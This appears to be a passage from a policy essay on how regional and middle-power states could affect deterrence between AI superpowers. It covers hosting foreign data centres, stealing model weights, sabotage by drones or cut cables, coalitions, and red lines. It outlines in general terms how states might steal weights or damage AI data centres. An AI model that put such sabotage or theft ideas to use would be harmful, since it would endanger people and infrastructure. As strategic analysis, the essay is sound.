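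A state could also get a regional monopoly on frontier AI from an ally, as Israel might from the United States. Iran could not end that advantage by bombing Israeli laboratories, because the model's weights and most of the chips that run it would be in the United States. Iran could strike the hardware only where an American company had installed it within range.

### Hosting a great power's computers

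A host country matters to MAIM if its guest does important ASI research there and the guest's rivals know or suspect it. The United Arab Emirates is the best candidate if its planned 5-gigawatt campus is built in full, but the first 200 megawatts equal only 3 or 4 per cent of the capacity Leicht attributes to one leading American laboratory.

China or Russia would have little reason to attack the campus if it only served customers, but a strong reason if it were training an ASI. The same chips can do both, so an outsider could not easily tell which was happening. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres are weak evidence for MAIM, since Iran said it attacked the sites because of their military use.

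Hosting a great power's project in a regional state could make it easier to attack. Delaney thinks fear of retaliation is a strong reason for China not to strike data centres on American soil. Striking a site in the Gulf would be less provocative, though still dangerous, with American staff inside and an American air base nearby. The campus also gives spies another place to steal model weights, because OpenAI must load them onto the chips there.

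Defending the site against Iran could also worry China. Hendrycks and Khoja advise developers to avoid protection that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because MAIM works only while each side's projects remain vulnerable. After the Iranian attacks, Emirati officials considered underground halls and mountain sites. Building them might lead Beijing to conclude that Washington was moving its most important computers out of reach. This is only a possibility for now, since the mountain sites would hold sensitive military data, but a regional conflict could directly weaken deterrence between the United States and China in this way.

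### Entering late

A regional state could start its own AGI project if the cost fell far enough, but it would also need to finish before the leader could stop it. Suppose the first successful training run costs $10 billion. If better algorithms keep halving the computation needed every eight months, the same run would cost $100 million after about four and a half years, and even Pakistan could pay for it. It would take less time if chips also became cheaper, and more if the state lacked experienced researchers.

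A regional state that delays its own AGI project may start far too late. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) argues that once AI does most AI research, the state with the best AI also improves fastest, so its lead grows. Hendrycks and Khoja expect AI to go from recursive self-improvement to superintelligence in months to years. If the leader could defeat any army by then, it could also stop a newcomer's project.

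AGI might also arrive gradually and bring no such dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) contrasts people who see a winner-take-all contest with people who see an ordinary technological race. In an ordinary race, a latecomer would eventually succeed, but its neighbour would have much less reason to sabotage it, because the same technology would soon be available to both. Late entrants matter to AGI deterrence only if AGI gives a state a large advantage over its neighbours and the leaders neither prevent others from getting it nor share it.

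Stealing weights would be much faster than waiting for costs to fall. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney write that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Some poorer states have skilled hackers too. American investigators blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, but that theft does not prove that North Korea could take several terabytes from a laboratory unnoticed.

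A country that stole an AGI would still need chips to run it. If the AGI were the size of Kimi K3, each copy would need about sixteen chips, so the 10,000 chips in South Korea's planned programme could run about 600 copies. Each copy can work on several tasks at once, so together they could do the work of thousands of researchers, but they would need many more chips for their experiments. Delaney doubts that even China could compete with the same models and fewer chips, and North Korea would find it harder still. It could use a stolen AGI for hacking or weapons design, but probably not for recursive self-improvement.

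If North Korea stole the weights of a frontier model, South Korea would have reason to fear that the North would hold a monopoly on such AI on the peninsula. Sabotaging the model would achieve little, because the North could keep spare copies of the weights, but South Korea could try to destroy the North's chips or ask the United States, its ally, for access to a better model.

### Attacking instead of training

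A state that cannot build AGI may still be able to delay someone else's project. The first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus costs 30 billion dollars, more than 800,000 times the price of a LUCAS attack drone. A drone cannot destroy a whole campus, but the difference in cost gives poor states an influence over AGI projects that they cannot have as developers. Delaney's examples of covert sabotage, such as hiring local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage a grid connection, are cheaper still.

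Russia is the most plausible saboteur. It is fighting a regional war and its own AI is weak, but it has a large nuclear arsenal and experienced hackers. Delaney argues that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects because it cannot otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that such a state might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' models.

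Most states are much weaker than Russia. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* concludes that no middle power can robustly deter the superpowers from racing, using a broad definition of "middle power" that includes states with nuclear weapons. Schwab and colleagues define an AI middle power more narrowly, as a state that hosts no frontier developer but can still influence how companies use models on its territory.

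A few middle powers could slow the race. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could refuse to supply parts of the chip industry, though the superpowers would probably replace them within a few years. Nuclear-armed middle powers could threaten to use their weapons, but *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls any such red lines "hazy and terminal", because nobody can say exactly when a foreign project becomes intolerable and a nuclear strike, unlike a cyberattack, leaves no room for a milder warning first. These threats are also limited by missile range. Pakistan's tested missiles cannot reach the United States, though North Korea's longest-range ones may.

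A regional war could also delay AGI without anyone intending it. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory in advanced AI chips, and a war on the Korean Peninsula could stop production. This might delay the leading AGI projects longer than any sabotage North Korea could carry out.

More states may have a motive to stop an AGI project than have the means to do so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that humanity could lose control of AI in an arms race, so a state might want to stop a project no matter who was likely to win. Leicht gives a more ordinary motive in *The Awareness Gap*. Countries that AI leaves behind might try to hinder its progress, and volatile regional powers could become "destitute and desperate".

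No state has publicly claimed an attack meant to slow an AGI project. The threat of retaliation would deter many states, and a leading company can move work between sites and rebuild what it loses. A saboteur that relied on downloaded models would also face defenders with better ones, and AISI's tests suggest that this disadvantage matters most against well-protected networks. Delaney's standard of a six-month delay is therefore hard for a regional state to meet alone.

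### Joining a pool

According to the *Blueprint*, mid-sized economies that do not build AI together face a choice. They can rely on American or Chinese systems and risk data theft and loss of access, or limit their use of those systems and risk falling behind economically and militarily. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, instead see adapting frontier AI to government and business as the race that middle powers can win. Leicht did not estimate the cost of a joint frontier programme until after the shutdown of Anthropic's models four months later.

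A pooled AI project would affect AGI deterrence only if it came close to the frontier and its members stayed together under pressure. Neither condition has been met yet, because no coalition has committed the money. A successful project might calm the race, since a third developer close behind the leaders would make a monopoly less likely. It would also be hard to hide, because dozens of ministries and thousands of staff from different countries would leak. Rivals would then have less reason to assume the worst.

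Even India and Pakistan could both join a coalition to stop others from building ASI, because members would not have to trust each other with model weights. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes such a coalition. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider continued dangerous research, members would escalate to sanctions and embargoes, and in extreme cases could claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would take effect once its members had 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population.

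The EU and India together have a little over a fifth of world output and nearly a quarter of the world's population, enough to meet both thresholds. If India, the United States and China all stayed out, the EU would need a long list of other countries to meet the population threshold. India could therefore have more influence over AGI by signing a treaty than by training a model. But India buys chips from American companies and its firms run Chinese models, so the United States and China could both make joining expensive. The proposal also concedes that even complete economic isolation may not stop a superpower that believes ASI is within reach.

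Most regional states are more likely to choose a patron. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes a strategy of committing fully to one superpower's AI in exchange for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls the extreme version the "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the patron reaches ASI first, keeps control of it, avoids a catastrophic war and then respects its ally's independence. If each condition were 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, the wager would succeed about 41 per cent of the time.

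Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, advises middle powers to bargain while the United States still needs them to beat China. The advice is for rich democracies with influence over AI, such as Japan and South Korea. Pakistan and Iran have much less to offer it.

### Red lines, observation and credible threats

Critics of MAIM have focused on three problems, all of which already affect the United States and China. Additional states worsen some of these problems more than others.

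Wildeford and Delaney object that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually, so a state could approach ASI in steps each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line, and that a line can deter without being precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. David Abecassis thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that most projections give months or years.

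Two rivals need one understanding of what would provoke them, and ten would need 45 if each pair made its own. Few of the additional pairs matter, because a state that cannot start recursive AI self-improvement cannot cross the main red line. States that host American models are the exception, because nobody has said whether an attack on a foreign data center running them would count as an attack on an American AGI project.

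Observing AI projects is a larger problem. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold notes that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress may also come too quickly to detect, and monitoring many laboratories at many sites stretches intelligence services. Spying creates suspicion, since an agent who can monitor a project can also steal from it. A state might miss a real threat or attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge these dangers but say that they come with any ASI race, and that MAIM at least gives states a reason to allow inspections.

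Washington could notice a large regional project fairly easily, since its chips would probably come from Nvidia and it would use a lot of electricity. Regional states, with their small intelligence services, would find it harder to understand American and Chinese projects. Suppose each state had a 2 per cent chance each year of wrongly concluding that a rival was about to build ASI. With two states, the chance of at least one such error would be 4 per cent a year, and with ten it would be 18 per cent. Most of the ten would have little ability to act on the error, but a nuclear-armed state or one close to a foreign AI campus could.

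*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* points out that uncertainty might be dangerous even if ASI were decades away. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could make the world more stable. If the danger lies in not knowing who is ahead, a shorter period of uncertainty would help. But regional states have the least information, so they might be the last to benefit.

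The third problem is whether anyone would believe the threat. Wildeford and Delaney think that fear of nuclear escalation could deter China from striking, and that a strike might fail because a developer can move and rebuild its machines. Three RAND analysts led by Iskander Rehman add that a state that gives in loses its project just as an attacked state does, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined state would have to spend money on defences instead of research, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions and give others grounds for tougher measures.

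Threats from regional states would be even less credible, because the leading states could punish them at lower risk. But their presence could make great-power sabotage easier to disguise. If a dozen states had a motive, China could damage an American data centre and leave evidence that pointed to Iran. Wildeford and Delaney warn that AI could imitate another country's methods. Hendrycks and Khoja say deterrence does not require attribution, and it is true that the threat of sabotage can deter a project without it. But the victim may still retaliate, and it could choose the wrong country. The worst outcome would be what Cold War strategists called catalytic war, in which a third party provokes two powers into fighting each other.

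### When a regional project would count

Computing is the first requirement for a project that rivals would consider sabotaging. The project would need chips to run many AI researchers, and many more chips to test their ideas. South Korea's planned 10,000 chips might be enough to run the researchers but not the experiments. Crossing 10^26 operations would not be enough for rivals to consider sabotage, since companies have done that without starting a recursion.

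Intent and secrecy would affect how others judged that computing. India says that it trains models for Indian languages and public services, and its models fit that description. A government that bought the same number of chips to automate AI research would alarm its neighbours much more, especially if they discovered that it had hidden them, because the secrecy would suggest that the project was worth hiding. Hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult, since they would use about 200 megawatts at Leicht's power figures, and an importer would have to get them past American licensing officials or smuggle them in.

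Who could stop a regional AGI project, and how, depends mostly on its patron. Washington could stop a project that ran on Nvidia chips and American software without a military strike, by refusing licences and spare parts. A project that ran on Huawei chips with Chinese support would be harder to stop this way. If Washington sabotaged it, China might treat that as an attack on its own programme, and the regional project would become part of the AI contest between the two countries.
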